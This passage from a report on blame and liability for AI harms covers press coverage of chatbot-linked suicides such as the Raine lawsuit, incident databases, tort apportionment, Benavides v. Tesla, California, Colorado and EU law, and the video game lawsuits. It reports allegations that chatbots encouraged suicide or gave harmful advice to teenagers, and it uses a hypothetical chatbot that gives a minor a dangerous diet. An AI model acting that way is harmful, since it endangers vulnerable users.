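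| Main cause put forward | Articles |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of the AI system | 45 |
| Company or design choices | 8 |
| Mixed or unclear | 6 |
| Failure by regulators or platforms | 2 |

No article listed in the results mainly blamed the victim or the family. Most put the chatbot's behaviour ahead of the decisions of the company that built it. Some people take this distinction literally, even though the chatbot's replies come from the company's product. One of the mock jurors described earlier blamed an AI for deleting records and cleared the company because it "wasn't directly involved".

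Iyengar asked about causes and remedies separately, and the answers differ in this coverage. Of the 60 articles with an entry on regulation, 51 included calls for it. A reporter can thus present a chatbot as the cause of one death and the government as responsible for preventing the next, which makes many of these stories partly thematic.

Reporters were fairly cautious in their causal wording. They most often used "alleged" (33 of 61), sometimes "contributed to" (14) and seldom "caused" (5). But only 4 of the 71 articles acknowledged an alternative explanation, and 38 gave no clear information about the person's history of mental illness. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and police or medical documents in one.

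Lawsuits help explain this pattern. Of the 45 articles with an entry on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Hudon and colleagues suggest that litigation gives reporters an organised narrative, identifiable people and documents to quote. Plaintiffs also name defendants in their complaint and have no reason to dwell on other causes. A family that never sues is less likely to appear in the news.

Some of the figures reflect the choice of search terms. Hudon and colleagues searched for "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide", so those products and that outcome were bound to be common in the results. The study also counts articles, so a famous case appears several times. The finding about alternative explanations depends less on the search terms, but a few heavily covered lawsuits could still account for much of it.

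Social media posts are another source. *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* describes a method for finding who gets the blame in tweets about AI incidents. Twitter users often held the AI accountable for bad outcomes but judged humans by their intentions, much as participants do in experiments. They also blamed things that the experiments had not included as options, such as biased data.

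### Seven headlines about one filing

In November 2025, OpenAI answered the lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said he had misused the chatbot. Seven headlines about the filing show how much the presentation of blame can vary for the same event, but they are far too few to measure anything about the press.

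Three outlets led with OpenAI's denial and made the company the subject of their headlines. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position in neutral words. Sky News' *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death* (2025) is similar, but the word "allegations" reminds readers that there is another side. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* uses the phrase "ChatGPT's blame", which implies that the blame already belongs to the chatbot.

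Other editors led with the accusation against Raine. Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* (2025) presents the defendant as the accuser and puts "misuse" in quotation marks to show that it is the company's word. The full headline of heise online's *OpenAI*, "OpenAI: Suicide assistance is misuse of ChatGPT", gives the company's argument without quotation marks. The article opens with the sarcastic remark that the problem always lies with others. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* makes the filing its grammatical subject and uses the company's description of what Raine did, "rule violations", which the rest of the headline calls a "potential cause" of his death.

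Futurism went furthest with Tangermann's headline, *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*, which attributes to OpenAI a blunter statement than the passage quoted in the article. In that passage, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that misuse had "caused or contributed to" the harm, "in whole or in part", and questioned whether anyone could attribute a cause at all. The line beneath the headline includes the family's lawyer's description of the response as "disturbing".

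Raine's parents are not the subject of any of the seven headlines. OpenAI was the news because it had made the latest move in court, just as the Canadian mother was the news when she sued. The headlines also leave out the other people in Raine's life. According to the longer Bloomberg text in Carrier Management, OpenAI's filing also said that Raine had told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. No headline used that claim, which would have introduced other people who might be blamed.

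Many of the reports relied on the same few sources. Gizmodo noted that NBC News and Bloomberg had written about the filing without linking to it, and that it was not yet on the court's website. Newser and Futurism both cited NBC. Much of what other outlets could report therefore came from the passages those two newsrooms had picked. The chat logs raise a similar problem. OpenAI (2025) complained that the family had quoted selected portions of them and submitted the transcripts under seal. Until a court unseals such records, readers see only the excerpts that one side or the other has chosen.

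### Humanlike language

In the Straits Times headline, ChatGPT "encouraged" a suicide. Critics worry that such verbs lead people to treat software as an agent and so to blame it instead of its makers. Hou, Hao, Park and Linzen tested this in an experiment included in the survey mentioned earlier, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

The study recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read a packet of seven or eight pages adapted from published articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the packets described the systems in humanlike terms, with phrases such as "how they think", and the other half replaced these with phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible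 each was for the harms in short scenarios. If humanlike wording shifts blame, the rankings should have changed more in one group than in the other.

Across both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of humanlike wording on the responsibility assigned to the user, the developer or the AI. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on the developer's rank but was inconclusive about the user and the AI. Humanlike wording also had no clear effect on views about loss of control, safety testing or AI's effect on society.

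To check whether this null result meant only that a few pages cannot change anyone's mind, the researchers gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Those readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their rankings of users and developers hardly changed. The data were nearly five times as likely if the reading had no effect on the user's rank as if it had one, and about three times as likely for the developer's rank. A text can therefore make people more worried about AI without changing whom they hold responsible.

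Hou and colleagues had people read explanatory articles about technology in general, then asked them about unrelated harms. They did not vary the verb in a report of a death and ask who was to blame for it. Their study counts against the idea that humanlike language about AI quickly changes people's general views of responsibility. It leaves open whether "encouraged" in a headline changes whom readers blame in that case, or whether years of such headlines have an effect.

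### Where the frame comes from

Reporters sometimes get help from campaigners in working out the wider meaning of a case. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns for safer technology, describes its part in the Raine case in its *Litigation Case Study*. It advised the family's lawyers on technical matters as an expert consultant when they launched the suit in August 2025. It also helped with publicity, and says it "drove vital messaging" about chatbots' flattery, memory and humanlike design, and about the race for market dominance. Its staff appeared on NBC News, Fox News, Bloomberg and *The Daily Show*.

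This work combines the two kinds of frame by drawing an audience with one boy's story and presenting it as an example of how an industry designs its products. The organisation says it still uses the family's story in its policy work and connects it to "wider systemic concerns". It associates the case with results including national coverage, a Senate hearing at which Raine's father testified, and a statement by a federal trade commissioner that began with Raine's story.

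The account is also a fundraising document that ends with a request for donations, and it presents several disputed claims about the chats as facts. The organisation has good reason to emphasise its own influence, and journalists might have covered the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT in much the same way without its help. The page does establish, however, that people with a policy aim helped present the case from the day it began.

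Other groups act as both lawyer and publicist. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The press release carries a line in a parent's voice above its text: because OpenAI may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine". A reporter on a deadline can take a quotation, a defendant and an accusation of negligence from the same page. OpenAI also gives reporters material. In a blog post about its answer to the Raine suit, it said that the court needed the full picture, including "difficult facts" about Adam Raine's mental health and life circumstances.

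### Databases built from the news

Press coverage also affects how researchers and governments see AI harms, because the main public records of AI incidents consist largely of news reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers and editors had added 962 incidents and 4,743 reports by March 2025. Its founders modelled it on aviation databases, which contain the findings of professional investigators, but it mostly contains what journalists could find out.

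An incident is recorded only if a journalist hears of it and thinks it worth a story, usually because it is surprising or controversial. Someone must then submit the story, almost always in English, and an editor must accept it. Slow or poorly understood harms tend to drop out early in this process. The number of reports on an incident is also a poor measure of public interest, because one person often submits most of them. One such person told Richards and colleagues about stopping the search when new articles no longer added anything or when time ran out. A cluster of seven incidents about ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, may partly reflect the interests of a small team of editors.

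Richards and colleagues therefore used the database to study how people react to incidents, not how often incidents happen. The editors had tagged 163 reports as official responses from developers or deployers, but 97 per cent were not. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. In others, a company spokesperson answered a journalist's question, often by blaming a third party or the user. For instance, when a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

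Incidents were less likely to have a tagged response when the same organisation had built and deployed the system, and so was the obvious culprit. These made up about 45 per cent of all incidents but only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly involving faked images or voices, made up 9 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of those with responses. Richards and colleagues suggest that people who had nobody to complain to turned to schools, the police and lawmakers instead. That would have given reporters more reactions to cover, so the pattern may partly reflect news coverage.

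Databases of news reports can also present blame as more certain than the press does. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news reports into incidents and adds summaries written by AI. One entry, OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), concerns a 16-year-old in England. According to its summary, the AI's failure to withhold harmful information "directly contributed to his death". The entry labels the text as AI-generated and includes a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. But someone who counts or searches the entries will find a causal claim without the word "alleged", which reporters often use.

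There is still a case for using news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) presents it as a way to add social context to risk assessments that otherwise focus on the technology. News also arrives quickly and covers people who never appear in a company's records. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. This is a sound use of the data if readers remember that a theme can fade from the news while the harm continues.

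### The scapegoat objection

Some critics think the whole pattern of coverage is mistaken. Four law scholars, Frazier, Frye, Goodyear and Miers, argue in Techdirt's *Human Problems* that AI is the latest in a long line of scapegoats that includes comic books, rock music and video games. They write that suicide risk comes from a combination of personal, family and social conditions, not a single cause. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, had shown anxiety, depression, severe lack of sleep and withdrawal from teachers and peers. In their view, blaming the chatbot makes the problem look fixable by age checks or a redesign, and draws attention away from school counselling, mental health care and places where teenagers can meet.

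*Before We Blame AI For Suicide*, another article on the technology-policy blog Techdirt, argues that if experienced psychiatrists cannot tell which of their patients will die by suicide, a journalist or lawyer cannot know that someone would have lived without a chatbot. One review of the research found that about half of people who die by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. The article concedes that some chatbot conversations could make a crisis worse.

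The critics have good evidence for their complaints about the coverage itself. Miers (2026), in *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, objects that reporters fixate on the chats and pay little attention to earlier warning signs or why people missed them. That fits the finding that only 4 of 71 articles mentioned another explanation. Guidelines for reporting suicide also support the criticism. The World Health Organization and, in Britain, the Samaritans both warn journalists against reducing a suicide to a single cause. They also advise telling readers where to find help, which 53 of the 71 articles did not do.

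But a reporter can follow those guidelines and still hold a company partly responsible. When several things contribute to a death, naming one does not rule out the others. The investigators of the Tempe crash named four parties, and nobody took that as a reason to excuse them all. A person's earlier depression may even strengthen the case for care, because a company with many millions of users can expect some to be vulnerable.

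The argument from psychiatry has a similar weakness. Doctors struggle to predict suicide largely because patients hide their intentions or do not yet have them. In the lawsuits, families allege that the users told the chatbot about theirs. OpenAI's defence is that ChatGPT directed Raine to help more than 100 times, which implies that the system had repeatedly detected signs of danger. The chatbot's response to those signs is then what matters. As one reader commented under the Techdirt article, we don't blame psychiatrists for failing to prevent a suicide, but we would if they had encouraged it.

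It is harder to say what a good response would be. In Fortune (2025), a doctor named Mehrotra said that he has a duty to intervene when a patient seems at high risk, and that society even lets doctors restrict the patient's liberty. He said chatbots have no such duty and mostly tell the person to call a hotline. Miers asks what companies should do differently when a user indicates suicidal intent. Without some answer, neither a company's critics nor its defenders can say what it should have done or whether it did enough.

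## How the law turns blame into shares of liability

A court hearing a claim for damages has to decide what the company should have done and how much it owes for not doing it. The court mostly applies tort law, the part of civil law that lets people claim money from those who wrongly injured them. Tort law is much older than computers, and in the United States it varies by state.

### From a harm to a payment

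In the earlier example, a fifteen-year-old follows a chatbot's dangerous diet and ends up in hospital. Suppose a small start-up offers the chatbot, a large developer built the model behind it, and her losses come to $100,000.

She first needs a defendant. She cannot sue the AI system, so she has to attribute its actions to a person or a company, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. An online company may then ask the court to dismiss the case under Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. The law would protect a forum where a stranger had posted the same diet. The start-up has a weaker claim to that protection because its own product wrote the diet, although it could argue that the model only reworked what other people had written.

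If the case goes ahead, she can claim negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. She has to show that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the two are closely enough connected, which usually means that an injury of that kind was foreseeable. These legal requirements resemble the Path Model's questions about causation, obligation and capacity, but a claimant who fails to prove any one of the legal requirements gets nothing.

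She can also sue over the product itself, for a defective design or a failure to warn. In a design-defect claim, she argues that the product's design makes it dangerous whatever content passes through it, which may also help her get around Section 230. Florida courts use two tests for a defect, which Tesla (2025) set out in a court filing about a fatal crash. Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. A failure-to-warn claim concerns missing or inadequate instructions and warnings, though companies generally have no duty to warn of obvious dangers.

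The start-up may raise the misuse defence, perhaps because she lied about her age to get an account. Under the first Florida test, the defence is weak if the company could reasonably have foreseen the misuse, and children lying about their age is easy to foresee.

When several parties are at fault, the jury usually assigns each a percentage of the fault, which lawyers call apportionment. The judge then applies the state's rules to turn the percentages into sums of money, which the plaintiff still has to collect. Jurors normally don't hear who can afford to pay, because courts treat a party's wealth as irrelevant to its fault.

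### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Suppose the jury gives the girl 10 per cent of the fault, the start-up 50 and the developer 40. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts her 10 per cent from the award. A handful of states still use contributory negligence, under which any fault of her own bars her from recovering anything.

Another set of rules determines how much each company owes the victim. Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole recoverable sum from either company. Reallocation is a compromise in which the court divides an unpaid share among everyone else at fault, including the victim.

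| Rule on her own fault | Rule on the companies' shares | She collects if both can pay | She collects if the start-up cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | Proportionate liability | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| Comparative negligence | Reallocation | $90,000 | $80,000 |
| Comparative negligence | Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Any | $0 | $0 |

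If everyone can pay, the rule on the companies' shares makes no difference to the girl. If the start-up is bankrupt, the rule determines who bears its $50,000 share. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays that share and is left with a worthless claim against the start-up. This can be very hard on a defendant with little fault. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the victim and one defendant are each 1 per cent at fault and a second defendant is 98 per cent at fault, yet the victim can collect $99,000 from the first defendant alone. Under proportionate liability, the girl bears the $50,000 loss instead, even though she had no more control than the developer over whether the start-up stayed solvent.

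Many states use thresholds to decide who can collect and who must pay. Under one common rule, a victim with half the fault or more collects nothing. Under another, a defendant is liable for every defendant's share only if it has at least 51 per cent of the fault. With the start-up bankrupt, a developer with 50 per cent of the fault would owe the girl $50,000 under the second rule, while one with 51 per cent could owe her $90,000.

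Real juries may respond to thresholds more than the mock jurors did. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 per cent of the blame in states where doing so would bar the victim from any compensation. Those states may differ in other ways, however.

### Blaming someone who is not on trial

The companies could also argue that the girl's father should have noticed what she was doing. Children rarely sue their parents, so he is probably not a defendant, and nobody at the trial has the job of defending him. Lawyers call blaming someone who is not a defendant the "empty chair" defence.

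If the jury can assign fault to him, it might give him 30 per cent, the girl 10 per cent and the two companies 60 per cent. Under proportionate liability, she could then collect at most $60,000 from the companies. In a state that keeps him off the verdict form, the jury must divide all the fault between the girl and the companies. If it keeps the same ratio between them, the companies' share rises to about 86 per cent and she can collect about $86,000.

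States differ on whether juries should count the fault of people who are not in the case. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Fabre v. Marin* (1993) that they should, while the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that juries must leave out defendants who have already settled. New York's highest court held in *Holodook v. Spencer* (1974) that children can't sue their parents for careless supervision, and that other defendants can't make the parents contribute to the damages on that ground.

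The parent's position changes if the child dies, because the parent is then often the person suing. In many states, a parent's fault reduces the damages that parent can recover for the death. A company therefore has a financial reason to ask what the parent knew about the app, even where it could not have used the parent's conduct as a defense against an injured child's claim.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

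In 2025, an American jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between a driver and the maker of his driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was seriously injured.

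The plaintiffs sued McGee separately and settled with him (Fortune, 2025), so he was not a defendant when their case against Tesla was tried. Tesla argued that he alone caused the crash. His foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision.

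The plaintiffs said that Autopilot had three design defects. Drivers could use it on a road like that one, it checked their attention through their hands on the wheel instead of with a camera, and the automatic brakes did not react to obstacles outside the car's lane. Tesla's point about other cars answers the claim about the brakes well. It is less convincing on the other two claims, which concern whether McGee should have been able to rely on Autopilot there or look away for so long.

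Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed some claims but allowed the main ones to go to a jury. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), she reasoned that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She let the failure-to-warn claim proceed partly because drivers might have trouble finding information about Autopilot's risks in the car's touchscreen manual.

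On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* put the whole verdict at $329 million and described it as the first to find Autopilot defective. The sums, in millions of dollars, divide as follows:

| | Whole award | McGee's 67 per cent | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Angulo | 70.0 | 46.9 | 23.1 |
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | 59.0 | 39.5 | 19.5 |
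| Punitive damages | 200.0 | – | 200.0 |
| Total | 329.0 | 86.4 | 242.6 |

McGee had already settled and was not a defendant at trial, but the jury still assigned him two-thirds of the fault. Tesla does not have to pay his $86.4 million share of the damages, and the verdict does not require him to pay it either. In Illinois, his name would probably not have been on the verdict form.

If McGee had been the one injured, he would have collected nothing in most states, because he was 67 per cent at fault. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* contrasts McGee's case with the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla. Chatbot cases are usually closer to those in which the driver was hurt, because the user is often also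 the victim.

The dispute after the trial was mostly about punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. In a brief for Tesla, the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). But punishment depends on how badly the defendant behaved, not on how its fault compares with another party's, so a company with a third of the fault could still deserve it. Tesla has a stronger argument in Florida's strict standard, which requires a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla says a state appeals court rejected punitive damages on a nearly identical record earlier in 2025.

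The fault split also affects the size of punitive damages, which Florida generally caps at three times the compensation. Tesla counts only its own share of the compensation, $42.6 million, which would limit the punitive award to about $128 million. If the court counted the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million, well above the $200 million the jury awarded.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported. The appeal was pending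 in August 2026, so the percentages and sums could still change.

### California: the AI did it

Tesla blamed a person, but a company could also try to blame the AI. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The provision began as Assembly Bill 316, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) gives the text.

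The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), states that there were no examples of a defendant using the defence successfully. It cites Air Canada's failed argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Supporters of the bill wanted to settle the question before companies spent years testing it in court. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that judges would read the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system had behaved.

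Legislators responded to that worry with amendments in September 2025. Under the final text, defendants can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and on the fault of "any other person or entity". A chatbot company in California therefore can't defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own, but it can argue that the user misused the chatbot or that a parent should have stepped in.

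Under AB 316, a real jury can still shift some blame to the victim or the user, as some of the mock jurors did. The claimant must also prove everything she had to prove before the law passed.

### Colorado: developer or deployer

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, addresses the division of liability between the companies. It covers claims under state law of unlawful discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, that an automated system materially influenced. It would not apply to a death involving a chatbot.

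In such a case, the court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The act does not create new joint and several liability, so a worker who wins against a bankrupt employer may not be able to collect the employer's share from the developer.

The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This gives developers a misuse defence with a useful limit, since a developer that advertises its software for screening job applicants can't avoid liability by forbidding that use in the small print.

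The act also voids most contract terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination. Without this rule, a large developer could make its customers agree to pay whatever a court later ordered the developer to pay. Nguyen and colleagues treat the division of liability between developer and deployer as mostly a matter for contracts, reasoning that both are companies able to negotiate. That reasoning is less convincing when one is a start-up that depends on the other's model.

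### The European Union: a defect without proof of carelessness

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Its introductory text says that the developer of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance notes. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

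A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and whether the product can keep learning after release. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm.

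Proving a defect in a large AI model could still be very difficult, so the directive helps claimants. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company does not. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions.

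Several of the directive's provisions would change the girl's case. Two companies liable for the same damage can be liable jointly and severally, so the start-up's bankruptcy would not reduce her claim against a developer whose defective model caused the harm. Neither company could use its terms of service to limit its liability to her. An act or omission by a third party does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so as the directive is worded, her father's lack of supervision should not reduce her award, although her own fault could.

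Applied to the Benavides figures, that rule would make Tesla liable for all $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, because the driver was a third party in relation to the people he hit. But the directive covers only compensation, so it would not allow the $200 million in punitive damages.

Each member state must put the directive into its own law. Less than four months before the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve more countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Until a country passes its law, victims there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Products already on sale stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules. Companies update chatbots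 often, so this exception could matter a great deal.

### Strict liability for AI

The EU rules impose a limited form of strict liability, in which the claimant still has to prove a defect. A broader version would make a company pay for any injury its AI caused, however safe the design.

One argument for strict liability is that carelessness is hard to prove from outside the company. The girl would need to know what tests the developer ran, what the results were and what better tests would have found, and the company holds most of that evidence. Another is that companies can insure against such losses or spread them over millions of customers, while a family bears its loss alone.

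Another argument for strict liability concerns incentives. According to the California committee's analysis, the threat of liability encourages companies to invest in testing and monitoring. The analysis makes this point about negligence, under which a company that takes reasonable precautions doesn't pay for the injuries that remain. Under strict liability it would pay for them, so it would have a reason to look for precautions that no court yet requires, or to keep the product away from people it is likely to hurt.

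Business groups answer that liability can also discourage safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the company might have reduced its exposure by leaving driver assistance out of the car, even though such features can save lives. It adds that brakes that react to obstacles outside the lane might also stop the car for no reason and cause a rear-end collision, and that jurors judging a 2019 car may treat features that became common later as if they had been obvious at the time.

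The Chamber directed its first argument at a design-defect verdict, but the argument is a more serious objection to broad strict liability. Suppose a driving feature prevents a hundred deaths a year and causes five. Under strict liability, its maker would pay for the five deaths and receive nothing for preventing the hundred, while a competitor that left the feature out would not pay for the deaths it could have prevented. The maker of a chatbot that persuades many people to seek help but makes a few worse would face the same problem. A defect test partly avoids this because the court can consider whether a safer version was feasible.

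The concern about hindsight is also reasonable, but there is less support for the related fear that juries target defendants for being rich. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued companies.

Under strict liability, a family suing over a suicide would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, though not that the company was careless. Causation may be the hardest question in such a case, and the company would still have a strong reason to point to other causes.

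The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect while the product was under its control. AI companies may well use this defence for behaviour that no available test would have revealed, which is close to what Matthias meant by a responsibility gap. Member states can opt out of the defence. According to Reed Smith, Germany is keeping it for most products and Finland will continue to exclude it. Someone injured by such behaviour in Germany may therefore have to bear a loss that the model's maker can be made to pay for in Finland.

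## Video games as an earlier case

Years before anyone sued over a chatbot, American families sued the makers of violent video games over killings by teenagers. Much as in the chatbot cases, these disputes involved a troubled young person, the parents, a software company, and politicians under pressure to act. The makers won nearly every case, and protecting children fell mostly to parents.

### The hearings of 1993 and the ratings

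In December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violence in video games. They concentrated on *Night Trap*, in which the player tries to save young women from attackers, and *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which the winner can rip out the loser's heart. Nintendo, one of the two big console companies, had sold a version of *Mortal Kombat* without blood, as if the maker should remove what might harm a child. Its rival Sega had left the blood available and given the game an age rating, as if the maker should inform parents and let them decide.

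The rest of the industry followed Sega in rating its games. Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission unless the companies produced their own system, and in September 1994 they set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board. Its ratings, such as Teen or Mature (17 and over), appear on each game's box. The companies could keep selling violent games without a federal regulator. The ratings also made it easier to blame a parent who bought a Mature game for a ten-year-old, because the parent had ignored a warning.

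### Paducah and Columbine

On 1 December 1997, Michael Carneal, aged 14, killed three students and wounded five at Heath High School in Paducah, Kentucky. Investigators learned that he regularly played *Doom*, *Quake* and other shooting games. He also owned a tape of *The Basketball Diaries*, a film in which a student dreams of killing his teacher and classmates. On 20 April 1999, two students killed twelve other students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado, and the police allegedly found that they were also devoted players of shooting games.

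Families from both schools sued the companies behind the games and the film. The Columbine suit sought $5 billion in punitive damages from 25 entertainment companies, according to Game Developer's *Midway Entertainment Requesting a Dismissal* (2001). It alleged that the games had made violence pleasurable and taught the gunmen to shoot well without teaching them any restraint.

Both suits failed before trial. In *Sanders v. Acclaim Entertainment, Inc.* (2002), Chief Judge Babcock dismissed the Columbine claims against the film and game companies that had requested dismissal. Five months later, in *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the Paducah suit in an opinion by Judge Boggs. At that stage judges assume the alleged facts are true, so neither court decided whether games had influenced the killers.

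The main obstacle for the families was foreseeability. Boggs called it a "slippery" concept and conceded that it was "not utter craziness" to predict that someone like Carneal existed. But millions of people played shooting games and at most a handful shot people in a classroom, so he found Carneal's reaction too unusual for the companies to have expected it. He drew on Kentucky cases about bars. A bar that serves a drunk customer may be liable if the customer then crashes a car, but not if the customer shoots someone, because a shooting is a much less likely result of serving alcohol.

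Babcock similarly reasoned that the companies might have guessed that a few disturbed people would react badly, but that a "speculative possibility" did not create a duty. Both judges relied on *Watters v. TSR*, a 1990 case brought by the mother of a *Dungeons & Dragons* player who had died by suicide. The *Watters* court had said that the only practicable way to keep the game from every fragile player would be not to sell it. Game makers could therefore win even when the person who died was the player, and in many chatbot cases the person who died was the user.

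Boggs's second reason concerned blame itself. Criminal law concentrates responsibility for a deliberate crime on the person who commits it and any accomplices. He wrote that making the companies pay too would send the message that the killer was not entirely responsible. This assumes a fixed amount of blame, so that blaming a company reduces the killer's share. In the bank-hack experiments, however, adding a developer to the story did not reduce how much people blamed a user who had ordered the crime. Boggs's concern is stronger as a point about what a court publicly declares than as a description of how people think.

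The families also argued that the games were defective products. Boggs answered that if a video cassette exploded, its maker would be strictly liable for the injury, but the ideas on the cassette were not a product. He added that making companies pay for the effect of ideas would raise serious problems under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Companies could not learn from a jury's verdict which precaution they should have taken, so he thought that limits on what children may see should come first from legislatures and regulators. He left open whether companies could be liable for features that communicate very little, such as the way a player controls a game, which the families had not complained about. Lawyers who now bring design-defect claims rely on a similar distinction between features and ideas.

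Parents fared worse than the companies. In 2001, families of Columbine victims reached a settlement of about $2.5 million with the gunmen's parents and people who had helped the pair get guns, with insurers covering most of it. Parents also figured in the reasoning that protected the companies. Babcock cited a 1979 suit against three television networks over a murder by a teenager. The judge in that case had noted that the claim required the networks to have anticipated that the boy's parents would let him watch so much violence, so the parents' tolerance counted as one more thing a company could not have foreseen.

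More recently, prosecutors have charged parents with crimes. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son killed four students at his school. Those cases centered on the gun his father had bought him and the warning signs his parents had ignored, and had little to do with games.

### *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*

In 2005, California's legislature took up the task Boggs had assigned to legislatures and banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with a fine of up to $1,000. The industry challenged the law before the state could enforce it, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Because the law restricted speech based on its content, California had to show that the ban served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary.

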